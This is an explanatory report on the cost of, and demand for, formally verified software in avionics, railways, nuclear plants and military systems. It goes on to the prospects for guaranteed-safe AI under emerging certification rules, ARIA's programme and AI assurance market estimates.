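A company that relies on tests must measure structural coverage to find out what the tests missed. That measure makes no sense for a proof, which covers every permitted input. In *Testing or Formal Verification*, Moy and Ledinot (2013) describe the checks that replace it under DO-333. Engineers must justify every assumption behind the proof, such as the range of the altimeters. They must show that the requirements specify an output for every input, and that the code has no unintended links between inputs and outputs. They must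 also look for code that serves no requirement, largely by reading the program. Since the proof concerns the source code, they must also show that the compiler preserved the properties they proved.

A company that proves its functions correct can avoid modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) for them. MC/DC had the least support of any activity in the 1999 survey.

### What Airbus and Dassault saved

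Souyris, Wiels and colleagues report in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* that Airbus has been building formal verification tools into its avionics work since 2001. For parts of the critical software on the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport, its engineers replaced unit tests, which check functions one by one, with "unit proof". An engineer writes each function's contract during design, a programmer writes the function in C, and a tool tries to prove that the code satisfies the contract. Airbus still tests the assembled software, because its high-level requirements are in ordinary language and the proofs do not cover timing or hardware.

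Moy and Ledinot report that unit proof takes less effort overall than unit testing, even counting the extra analysis of the compiler's output. Much of the saving comes during maintenance, because the tool can repeat the proofs automatically after a change. They give no percentage. Moy's employer sells proof tools, Ledinot worked at Dassault, and their co-authors worked at Airbus and other organisations involved in formal methods, so none of them was neutral.

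*Industrial use of a safe and efficient formal method based software engineering* (2020) describes an Airbus avionics process that verifies individual functions by unit proof and keeps unit tests as a back-up. Writing the design formally also lets software take over many of the design reviews.

Dassault's engineers wanted to show that the flight control software of Falcon business jets would keep working properly when it received abnormal inputs. This depended on a few hundred assertions, most of them limits on the value of a variable. Tests would have been costly and inconclusive, so engineers had checked the assertions by hand, which took about a person-month per release.

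With formal tools, an expert spends about a person-month preparing the first analysis. One tool computes the range of values each variable can take, which settles about 85% of the assertions, and theorem provers handle the rest. The ordinary verification team can then repeat the analysis on later releases until the algorithms change substantially. The tools save nothing on the first release and about a person-month on each later one. Over ten releases they would save roughly nine person-months, or less than $200,000 at the $250,000 per person-year assumed for Intel. That is small compared with the $25 million or more that full certification of a complex Level A system can cost.

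Other companies had similar motives. Rockwell Collins' *Formal Methods and DO 178C* (2012) puts lower cost first among the reasons for using formal methods on avionics, ahead of greater confidence and certification. Moy and Ledinot cite an estimate that projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on other development. The budget shares in the industry surveys suggest that most projects spend far less, but verification is still a large expense that proof could reduce.

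Airbus chose unit proof voluntarily, since it had to negotiate with the authorities before it could use the method. Its choice is good evidence that proof can compete with testing on price, but weak evidence of what Airbus would pay for safety beyond the required level. A company that must provide either tests or proofs will choose whichever is cheaper, even if it doesn't value the difference in safety.

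### The B method and Paris metro line 14

With unit proof, programmers write code and then prove that it meets its specification. In the B method, engineers start from a mathematical specification and refine it into a program in small steps, proving at each step that the new version satisfies the previous one.

Suppose a train must obey the lowest of several speed limits. The specification requires the answer to be one of the limits and no higher than any of the others, but leaves open how to find it. The engineer refines this into a loop that takes the first limit as its provisional answer, compares it with each of the others in turn and keeps the lower one each time. To prove the loop correct, the engineer states that the provisional answer should be the lowest limit examined so far throughout the loop. The proof has three parts.

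1. The fact holds at the start, when the loop has examined only one limit.
2. If it holds before a comparison, it holds after it.
3. Once the loop has examined every limit, the fact implies the specification.

The B tools generate these statements, called proof obligations, and prove most of them automatically. A translator turns the final refinement into ordinary code.

Paris metro line 14 opened in 1998 with no drivers, so no one on board could correct the software if it let a train go too fast or too far. *Météor* (Behm, Benoit and colleagues, 1999) describes how the supplier, Matra Transport, developed the safety-critical part in B. Its engineers wrote more than 110,000 lines of B, from which they generated 86,000 lines of Ada code. They dropped unit tests for this code but still tested the whole system. They found many mistakes while doing the proofs, but no bugs in the proved software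 afterwards, either in the remaining tests or in the first years of service.

*Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, a post to a system safety mailing list, collects data on several such projects. The proofs for a later project, the driverless shuttle at Charles de Gaulle airport, needed much less human help.

| | Line 14 | Airport shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of Ada | 86,000 | 158,000 |
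| Proof obligations | 27,800 | 43,610 |
| Share that needed human help | 8.1% | 3.3% |
| Time spent on those | 7.1 person-months | 4.6 person-months |

Human proof effort per line fell by about two-thirds between the two projects, long before AI could write proofs.

RATP, the state-owned company that runs the Paris metro, seems to have wanted B for its own reasons. It had turned to formal methods in the 1980s because it doubted that tests alone could justify confidence in the train control software on one of its suburban lines. The French state had to approve line 14, but no law required B. The European software standard EN 50128 did not appear until 2001, and it highly recommends formal methods but does not require them, even at SIL 4.

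The RATP case is the best evidence from the regulated industries that a customer wanted proof. RATP would have to run the trains, deal with any accident and face the public, and its engineers could judge the method. But RATP is a public body, like British Rail, so its choices may not reflect what a private railway would pay for. A driverless line also needed strong evidence of some kind to be approved, so RATP was choosing how to get approval as well as how much safety to buy.

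The B method spread from Paris to other cities, including New York, where the supplier used it for the Canarsie line's train control. That supplier was the successor to the company that had built line 14 in Paris, so New York may have received B because its supplier already worked that way. Most of the effort went into deciding what the software should do.

| Work on the Canarsie line software | Person-months |
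|---|---|
| Writing the requirements formally | 28 |
| Refining them into code | 9 |
| Human help with proofs | 9 |
| Functional tests | 9 |

### Darlington's shutdown software

*Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry* (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, 2011) describes how the regulator insisted on a mathematical proof after Ontario Hydro had finished the software for its Darlington nuclear plant in Ontario. The company presented the tested software for approval in the late 1980s. The plant has two independent computer systems that can shut down a reactor, with about 20,000 lines of code between them. They were the first safety systems in a Canadian nuclear plant to rely on software, and the regulator had no experience of judging one.

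The regulator hired the computer scientist David Parnas, who devised a way to check existing code mathematically. One team wrote tables specifying precisely what the software should do. A separate team read the code and wrote tables of what each part actually did, and a third team compared the two sets and investigated every difference. The teams did nearly all of this by hand.

Bill Kelly, who worked on the project for the utility, recalls 60- to 70-hour weeks for a year. Kelly's *Parnas Tables* puts the cost of the work at about $18 million, or about $900 a line. The figure apparently represents 60 people working 60 hours a week for a year at $100 an hour. Total spending was more than $30 million.

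Ontario Hydro agreed only "reluctantly", and Kelly's slides explain why it agreed. On the lower of two estimates of the plant's construction cost, interest came to about $1.8 million a day. The proof therefore cost about ten days' interest, and the finished plant could not earn anything until the regulator approved it. An owner in that position will pay for almost any evidence the regulator accepts. Lawford and Wassyng write that the company was "forced" to do the work, and its spending reflects the value of the licence.

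The regulator was satisfied that the systems would work safely and gave the plant a provisional licence in 1990, but it judged the software too hard to maintain. Any change might have meant repeating the whole exercise, so the licence allowed no changes, and the regulator told Ontario Hydro to redesign the software within a few years.

Kelly thinks the spending did not increase safety. The teams concentrated on whether the code matched its requirements and gave too little attention to the operating system's core, the compiler, timing and computer arithmetic. Wassyng and colleagues are more positive. They accept that the original exercise was extremely costly, but say it taught the company to write its requirements mathematically from the start and to verify the design and the code in separate, smaller steps. The regulator could then check a sample that the developers could not predict. Both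 accounts may be right, since Kelly is judging the first proof, while Wassyng and colleagues are mostly judging the method that grew out of it.

### Sizewell B's protection software

Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant that began operating in 1995, has a computerised protection system and a second one that uses no computers. Hansard's *Sizewell B* records a minister telling Parliament that nuclear inspectors would not consent to the use of the software until the plant's owner, Nuclear Electric, had made an acceptable safety case. The evidence Nuclear Electric offered included mathematical proof.

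The software had about 100,000 lines. The independent checks on it included document reviews, random tests and formal analysis. *Fallstudie*, a German university lecture on the system (Ulbrich, 2024), gives an estimate of 250 person-years for these checks, about as much as the supplier, Westinghouse, had already invested. That is fewer than two lines per person per working day, slower than the Eurocontrol range for all the work on Level A avionics software.

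Engineers did the formal analysis with MALPAS, a set of tools that works out mathematically how a program's outputs depend on its inputs. They analysed the code one procedure at a time and compared the results with the specification. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) gives the original account. The analysis produced about 2,000 comments, which Ulbrich breaks down as follows.

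| Result | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Possible malfunction of the protection system | None |
| Change to requirements or specification | About 40% |
| Change to code, not critical | About 8% |
| No change needed | About 52% |

The owner had paid for extensive checking, which found no dangerous fault. Much of the practical benefit was better documents. Five times as many comments led to changes in the documents as in the code. The engineers also compared the source code with the machine code in the computers and found 11 differences, one of which revealed a serious fault in the compiler.

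Random tests could be more useful here than they are for aircraft because the protection system had a looser target of at most one failure in 10,000 demands. Engineers ran about 55,000 random tests. If all of them passed and resembled real emergencies, they would support a limit of about one failure in 18,000 demands with 95% confidence. Nuclear Electric also wanted the formal analysis, presumably because inspectors could doubt both conditions.

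British nuclear operators have kept using proof. Atkins, an engineering company, won the contract to check the protection software for the two reactors at Hinkley Point C with the same tools. Modern Power Systems' *Atkins to verify Hinkley Point C protection software* calls it the biggest formal proof yet attempted with MALPAS. Repeat purchases suggest that buyers find the method useful, but they do not show that an operator would buy proof without regulation, because the British regulator still has to approve the software.

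### seL4 and DARPA's drones

Unlike the nuclear software, the seL4 kernel came from researchers who wrote the program and its proof together. The kernel is the core of an operating system and keeps the programs on a computer from interfering with one another. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the kernel has about 10,000 lines of C and 480,000 lines of proof. Design and programming took two person-years, the proof took 11, and improving the team's tools took another nine.

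At $250,000 per person-year, the kernel and its proof cost about $325 a line, or $550 including the work on tools. The developers put the cost at about $400 a line, compared with roughly $1,000 for conventional high-assurance software. By their comparison, proof costs less than half as much and gives stronger evidence. But the comparison favours their own method, and a buyer in a regulated industry would still have to pay for certification. The proved kernel was also slightly slower than a similar unproved one, taking 227 processor cycles instead of 206 to pass a message.

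The US military research agency DARPA used seL4 in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which tested whether formal methods could protect vehicles from hackers. At the start, a team of professional attackers took control of an ordinary quadcopter in flight. Researchers then rebuilt its software, which included about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code by the end of the first phase. They proved that the new software would not misuse memory, a flaw hackers often exploit, and that it would ignore any message without proper credentials. The attackers were given the source code and had six weeks to try, but could not break in remotely.

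In the second phase, the researchers added seL4 and put an unverified camera program on the same computer as the critical software. They gave the attackers full control of the camera's partition. The attackers destroyed the camera program during a flight, but could not escape from the partition or disturb the flight controls. Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can also carry a pilot, passed similar tests, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled.

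These results show that engineers can protect a large system by proving only a small part of it, which could make guarantees much cheaper. The results are weaker evidence of demand, because a public research agency paid for the work. Fisher and colleagues hoped that military contracts would start to require proofs and that suppliers could then use the same skills on products such as insulin pumps. They expect full proof to remain too expensive for some sectors, such as web entertainment, unless regulation, liability or insurance makes it necessary.

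### AI and the price of a proof

Nora Ammann, who now directs ARIA's programme, pointed out in a new version of Dalrymple's programme thesis in May 2026 that AI had lowered the cost of writing software faster than the cost of showing that it is correct. One of her examples is Claude Opus 4.6, which rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job estimated to take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks. She gives no comparable estimate for proved code. Her programme is funding tools that would let large numbers of AI agents produce proofs.

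AI is well suited to writing proofs because a small program can check every step, so a reviewer doesn't have to trust the author or read 480,000 lines written by a machine. AI could also ease a shortage of formal methods experts. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 study that put their number at fewer than 5,000 worldwide.

How much a buyer would save depends on how much of the work is proof. If AI cut the proof effort by 90%, a project like seL4 would shrink from 13 person-years to about three, a saving of 76%. The same cut on the Canarsie line would save only 15%, because more than half of the work there went into writing the requirements. AI can draft requirements too, but people still have to decide whether they are right. Ammann expects human attention to move to the specifications and assumptions for this reason. An outside party such as a regulator also needs grounds to believe that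 a proof applies to the delivered system. The comparison of source and machine code at Sizewell B served this purpose.

Cheaper proof could increase sales even if nobody came to value safety more. In the earlier example, a guarantee for 100 conventional signalling controllers was worth at most £86,000 to the railway. The railway would refuse a proof costing £3 million, but would buy it if AI brought the price down to £50,000.

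Even companies that want only the certificate would buy more proofs once proofs cost less than the tests they replace. Finding out whether a company also wants safety would require checking whether it proves anything the regulator has not asked about.

### What a proof takes for granted

The altimeter function shows how a correct proof can still leave an aircraft in danger. Suppose one altimeter fails and reads zero while the other correctly reads 40,000 feet. The function returns 20,000 feet, which meets its contract because it lies between the two readings. The fault is in the contract, which should have required the software to detect the disagreement. If the failed altimeter instead sends 65,000, that value violates the precondition and the proof no longer applies.

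CompCert is a compiler with a machine-checked proof that it translates programs faithfully. Fisher and colleagues report that researchers who tested several compilers with random programs found faults even in CompCert. Those faults were in a part that the proof did not yet cover and in the description of the hardware that the proof relied on. In the proved part, six years of computer time revealed none of the wrong translations that the researchers had found in every other compiler they tested.

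A proof therefore removes one source of risk and leaves the others unchanged. If engineers estimate a 0.1% chance that the code dangerously violates its specification, and a 1% chance that the specification or the model of the world is dangerously wrong, a perfect proof lowers the total from about 1.1% to 1%. Avionics may already be in roughly this position, since Rushby notes that its reported software incidents came from wrong requirements.

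Writing a specification formally helps with the larger risk because it forces engineers to say exactly what they mean. At Sizewell B, that led to hundreds of corrections. But someone who understands the plant still has to recognise each mistake. The altimeter's model of the world is a single range of numbers, which a pilot could check in a moment. The model for an AI system that controls an electricity grid would be far larger, and a cheaper proof would not make it easier to tell whether something was missing from the model.

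## Rules, programmes and surveys that test demand for verified AI

A company that wants to sell a guaranteed AI controller for an aircraft or a reactor needs a regulator who will accept it as well as a buyer who wants it. The controller would probably contain a learned component, today usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from a programmer's instructions. As of late 2026, aviation, railways and nuclear power have no established way to certify such components at the top integrity levels. A lack of sales at those levels may therefore reflect only this barrier to certification, not a lack of demand.

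### Aviation up to Level C

The usual evidence for aircraft software works badly for neural networks. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, explain why in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Every input exercises all the neurons in a network to some degree, so one test can achieve 100% structural coverage while revealing almost nothing. Engineers also cannot trace a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, to requirements such as detecting gliders in camera images.

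EASA will at first accept only systems whose learned parts are below Levels A and B. Developers must train these parts offline on examples with known answers, and the parts may not keep learning in service. The agency won't lower the required level just because a network is part of a larger system. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA describes these limits as deliberate boundaries within which innovation can develop.

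The European rules are unfinished. EASA published its first proposal in November 2025, covering general standards for AI that assists people or works with them. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments closed in March and that EASA had not responded to them by September. A second proposal will apply the general standards to particular parts of aviation. In June EASA (2026) also released draft guidance on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and on advanced automation that may operate with no human present.

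The FAA has no general rule for learned components and agrees with each applicant on what evidence is needed. It wants to start with less critical functions and move to more critical ones as it gains experience. This case-by-case approach leaves applicants more room to argue than EASA's limit does, but an applicant at Level A would have no agreed method to follow.

A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE has worked on the problem since 2019. Its draft standard, ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe, adds steps for choosing data, training a network and checking that the installed version behaves like the trained one. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) bars developers from using the first issue if the hazard analysis calls for a level above Level C. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The committee aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's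 *WG-114* still lists a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Members have not agreed on even initial guidance for Levels A and B.

Research has reached about the same point. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports that developers have shown learned systems are compatible with conventional assurance up to Level C for a few uses, such as recognising runway signs. Above that level, standard verification is not enough. It also cites a review of certification methods which found that formal verification, design restrictions and monitoring during operation each meet only some of the objectives.

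The authorities want numerical measures of a neural network's performance, whereas DO-178C sets no numerical targets for software. EASA wants quantified "generalisation bounds", which limit how far a network's performance on new data may fall short of its performance on the data used to develop it. The FAA wants measures of the deployed network's expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input and the statistical confidence in its output. Bezzecchi and colleagues say the FAA is concerned that the draft standard emphasises the development process over the finished network. Companies that need such numbers for approval could become early customers for quantitative guarantees. They would be spending to comply with regulation, but on a product much closer to guaranteed-safe AI than a Level A certificate is.

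Test data can support only modest limits on how often a system fails. In *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025), the chief executive of the avionics maker uAvionix recalls work in which developers flew more than 17,000 encounters between aircraft to train a collision-avoidance system. Suppose a developer set aside that many encounters for testing and the system detected the other aircraft every time. By the arithmetic used for failure-free hours, this would support a limit of one miss in about 5,700 encounters, provided that later encounters resembled the tests. That might be good enough for a system that helps a pilot who is also looking out of the window, but it would be far too weak for the only safeguard against a collision, where a mathematical guarantee would be most valuable.

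### Two early applicants

Collins Aerospace tried the FAA's approach with a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude. The function is Level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins described the network's design, training data and test results. After more than a year, the FAA agreed on how such evidence could satisfy the rules, but it did not approve a finished product.

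The network replaced an algorithm that needed more computation. Evans reports that Kyle Ford of Collins told a panel that the network "wasn't a new capability" and that the company wanted to test the path to certification. Collins was apparently investing in access to a future market. Its spending suggests that it expects to sell learned components, but not that airlines would pay for stronger evidence about them.

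The Swiss company Daedalean has attempted a more critical application with PilotEye, which uses cameras and neural networks to spot other aircraft, including gliders and drones that do not broadcast their position. The avionics maker Avidyne applied to the FAA for approval in December 2021, with EASA reviewing it at the same time, according to Future Transport News' *Behind the Scenes*.

The expected approval date then slipped. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* gave it as early 2025. By June 2025 the regulators had completed two of four audits, and the aviation news service AIN (2025) expected Level C approval by the end of the year. That October AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, wrote that no safety-critical AI had yet been certified for civil aviation. Meanwhile, the helicopter magazine Vertical reported that Destinus,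 which develops flight technology for civil and military customers, had agreed to buy Daedalean.

The application had thus taken almost four years without reaching approval, although Level C is open to learned components. Daedalean and Avidyne presumably persisted because they expected pilots to want the product. But pilots would be buying help keeping a lookout, and owners of factory-built aircraft cannot choose the same product with less assurance. An uncertified version for amateur builders, like the one Garmin sells of its G5, would make it possible to compare demand with and without certification.

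The panel's moderator, a former FAA certification engineer, expected learned systems to appear first in business aircraft. Earlier innovations such as synthetic vision, which draws the terrain ahead on a screen, started there because operators had the incentive and the money to pay for certification. Pilots may be harder to convince. The European Cockpit Association, which represents them, told Halldale that systems whose reasoning nobody can follow are unsuitable for safety-critical use and that human operators must remain the only decision-makers. A proof that a network's output stays within limits would not resolve either objection.

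### Railways, process plants and nuclear power

The railway and industrial standards give developers of learned components less help. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 mentions AI mainly as a way for software to correct its own faults, and recommends against it from SIL 2 upwards, though a developer could still use it by justifying the choice to the assessor. EN 50128 gave similar advice for railway software at all four levels. EN 50716, which replaced it, still relies on requirements, designs and code that people can trace and review. It has no list of methods for getting a trained network to meet SIL 4.

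The committees responsible for IEC 61508 and for AI standards have dealt with machine learning in companion documents while the main standard is under revision. The first, ISO/IEC TR 5469, appeared in 2024. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards can cover Class I. They are insufficient for Class II, but engineers can identify additional methods that would give enough confidence. Nobody knows of suitable methods for Class III. The document also distinguishes AI that performs a safety function from AI that only helps engineers develop one or is separated from the safety function. As a technical report, it gives advice but sets no requirements that a supplier could certify against. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to be more specific.

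A chemical plant can use AI without certifying it. A learned controller might adjust temperatures to save energy while a conventional SIL 3 system stands ready to shut the process down. If the controller does something dangerous once in 1,000 hours and the shutdown system misses one such event in 10,000, an accident happens about once in 10 million hours. This assumes that the two fail independently and that the shutdown system can recognise every dangerous state from its sensors. Where both assumptions hold, the owner has little reason to pay for a guarantee on the controller. The guarantee would be worth more where no simple device can recognise danger in time, as when a driverless train has to tell a person on the track from a shadow. Siemens and its partners worked on the safety case for that kind of system in safe.trAIn, a German research project.

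Nuclear regulators have so far published principles for AI. In September 2024 the American, British and Canadian regulators jointly recommended more care where a failure would do more harm and where the AI has more autonomy, but their paper is not a licensing standard. No operating reactor is known to rely on a learned component to shut it down. Plants have started with uses such as Comanche Peak's tool for drafting engineering reports. American owners are still replacing analogue protection systems with conventional digital ones, so few are likely to ask for learned ones soon.

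The rules are less restrictive for AI that helps to produce ordinary software. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that an AI tool may need no approval of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its output. An AI system could therefore write a proof about conventional Level A code for a separate proof checker to verify. A supplier could already sell that service under DO-333, without waiting for rules on Level A neural networks.

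### ARIA's applications and the change of course

ARIA planned to learn about customer demand by deploying AI systems with safety guarantees. It sought teams to build products around the gatekeeper that Dalrymple had proposed.

One of the teams it funded, SAILS, studied the supply of medicines. The team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in biopharmaceutical supply chains, modelled their processes mathematically and picked out the most promising uses. It is now working with industrial partners. The web page for Dalrymple's programme lists lower costs and more drugs delivered on time as the expected benefits. Like the owner of Limerick, these customers seem to want a better operation, with safety as a condition for getting it. ARIA's summary gives no price that any of them would pay.

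Medicine supply could still provide a good test of demand. A drug company can probably plan its deliveries with ordinary AI, because planning software does not usually need a safety certificate. If the company paid more for a tool with guarantees, it would be doing so by choice.

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled an £18 million award for a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning that the gatekeeper would need. It had paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing proposals, and it cancelled the award shortly before the deadline. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the programme would probably have chosen none of the teams. The last four or five leading models had all exceeded expectations, so general AI progress seemed likely to supply many of the same capabilities. The money went to tools for mathematical modelling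 and proof.

ARIA then moved the applications work to cybersecurity and cancelled a planned second call for "cyber-physical" applications, in which software controls physical equipment or operations. First-phase projects could run to their scheduled end, and ARIA considered extending a few.

It gave two main reasons. The programme had hoped to demonstrate a safer way to release powerful AI than through a general chat service. That made sense if developers might keep the most dangerous models from the public, but faster progress had shown that they would not. Ammann's revision of Dalrymple's thesis in May 2026 adds that countries had become less likely to agree in time to use advanced AI only behind gatekeepers. Neither reason was a lack of customer interest.

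However, the change removed a direct test of the 2024 argument about demand. The second call could have shown whether an energy or telecoms company would keep a guaranteed system in production after the grant ended. Without it, the main evidence from those sectors is the first-phase teams' interviews and models, and customers don't have to spend any money to give an interview.

Cybersecurity may produce evidence of demand sooner, because information technology gives faster feedback than physical infrastructure. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first product was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, whose connections increasingly run over the internet instead of dedicated wires. ARIA is currently calling for teams to build security-critical software in eight-week cycles, after which a separate team attacks it. Applicants need a credible plan for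 getting the software into use.

Many buyers of such software can choose it without a safety regulator's approval, and they would bear much of the loss from a successful attack. This was true of Amazon when it paid for its proofs. It was also true of Digital's customers, who did not buy enough VAX kernels to save the product.

Dalrymple also saw AI developers as users of the tools. They need difficult tasks for training new models, and a proof checker can grade the answers and is hard to cheat. A developer might pay well for that even if no customer asked for a guarantee.

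The May 2026 thesis repeats the original claim that the benefits of AI in balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains and designing clinical trials "run to hundreds of millions of pounds annually". These are benefits of using AI, and users might pay only part of that amount for a guarantee. Suppose AI would save a grid operator £300 million a year, and £20 million a year of human supervision and conventional safeguards would make it acceptably safe. The operator would then pay at most about £20 million a year for a guarantee that replaced those measures. If only a guarantee would satisfy the operator and its regulator, the operator could pay up to £300 million a year. The thesis has no figures for the alternatives, so it doesn't show how much a guarantee would be worth.

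Ammann lists adoption among the programme's unanswered questions, including how verified products will reach real operations and whether to hold another applications call in 2027, the programme's last year. The new tools will be open-source or permissively licensed by default. That should help them spread, but even heavy use would be weak evidence of what anyone would pay. Sales of the cybersecurity products, which may be commercial, would be better evidence.

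### Estimates of the AI assurance market

*Assuring growth* (Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, 2024), a briefing for the Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, cites an estimate that the world market for AI assurance technology will reach $276 billion by 2030. The estimate comes from Juniper Ventures, which invests in AI assurance companies and put the market at $1.6 billion in 2023. Sales would have to more than double every year for seven years to reach the 2030 figure.

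The estimate covers five kinds of technology.

| Category | Example in the briefing |
|---|---|
| Aligning AI with its developers' goals | Using existing AI systems to help with alignment research |
| Securing AI systems and infrastructure | Monitoring built into the hardware |
| Auditing AI systems | Tools that interpret a model's inner workings |
| Managing AI risk | Controlled access to parts of a model |
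| Authenticating AI content and agents | Identifiers for AI agents |

None of the examples is a proof that an AI system will behave safely. The closest example in the briefing is a proposed £10 million prize for methods that would let developers prove facts about a model, such as which safeguards they used in development, without revealing private data. These methods would prove how a developer built the model, not what the model will do. The forecast total does not separate proof from everything else, so the forecast could come true with almost no sales of guarantees.

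Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways believe that worries about reliability are holding back the use of AI and that companies would gain from managing the risk, but they call demand for some of the technologies "presently weak". They want the government to introduce mandatory standards and spend £50 million on prizes and similar rewards. They expect compliance requirements to create demand for assurance, much as emissions standards did for climate technology, and say the EU's AI Act is already doing so. On their account, much of the future market would be compliance spending.

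In *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), the UK government counted 524 companies supplying AI assurance in Britain, of which only 84 specialised in it. It estimated that they added £1.01 billion to the economy, and that this could grow to about £6.5 billion by 2035 with government help. The report uses "assurance" broadly, to include risk assessments, bias audits and performance tests, with formal verification as one technique among many.

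The two estimates are hard to reconcile. The British figure of £1.01 billion was about $1.3 billion, or four-fifths of Juniper's figure for the whole world in 2023. Even if the world market had doubled by 2024, Britain would have had two-fifths of it, whereas its share of the global cybersecurity market, which Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways use as a guide, was about 8.5%. The estimates must cover different things, and neither is a sound basis for predicting sales of a much narrower product.

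The government study also found that demand was held back because potential customers often did not understand the risks of AI, the rules that applied to them or what assurance could do for them. In a 2025 roadmap, the government said it would work towards professional standards for people who assess AI and would set up an £11 million innovation fund. Professional standards would help with the problem that Akerlof described, since buyers cannot easily tell a careful assessor from a careless one, but they would not show how many buyers want an assessment.

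### Audits and deadlines set by law

An Illinois law has created a small market for AI assurance. Signed in July 2026, it requires large developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, identifies it as the first state law to require such audits.

From 2028, these developers' payments to their auditors will be compliance spending, and they will be small compared with the forecasts. If ten developers each paid $2 million a year for an audit, the total would be $20 million a year. At that price, a market of $276 billion would require 138,000 audits.

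The period before 2028 is more informative, because a developer that commissions a comparable audit for 2026 or 2027 does so voluntarily, though it may only be preparing for the first compulsory one. It would be better evidence of demand if a developer paid for more than the law will require, such as a machine-checked proof about the software that protects its models from theft. The mandate alone gives developers little reason to buy such a proof, because an auditor can review a company's tests and procedures without one.

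The EU's AI Act covers far more companies. It requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, control data quality, keep records, allow human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. It does not require mathematical proof, and for most of the high-risk uses it lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, providers may assess their own compliance. The act will therefore create more work for people who write documentation and run tests than for people who prove theorems.

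For aircraft and railways, officials instead have to build the act's requirements into each sector's own rules. EASA wrote its November 2025 proposal in response to the act. Airlines and aircraft makers may also have wanted rules for AI, but the EU set the timing. Bezzecchi and colleagues say EASA's main worry about the SAE and EUROCAE standard was that it might arrive too late for this work.

The EU has since postponed the high-risk requirements. In June 2026 the Council of the EU gave final approval to simplified AI rules, as reported in EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The listed high-risk uses must now comply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as lifts must comply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

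The delay is a mild version of the fifth test, the relaxing of a rule. A company that valued assurance for its own sake would have carried on with the work it had planned for August 2026, while one that wanted only to comply could put it off for 16 months. Others will have continued because they had already signed contracts, or because stopping and restarting would cost more. Firms that sell AI audits and testing tools know which customers cancelled, postponed or kept their orders, and their records would show how much of the demand depended on the deadline.
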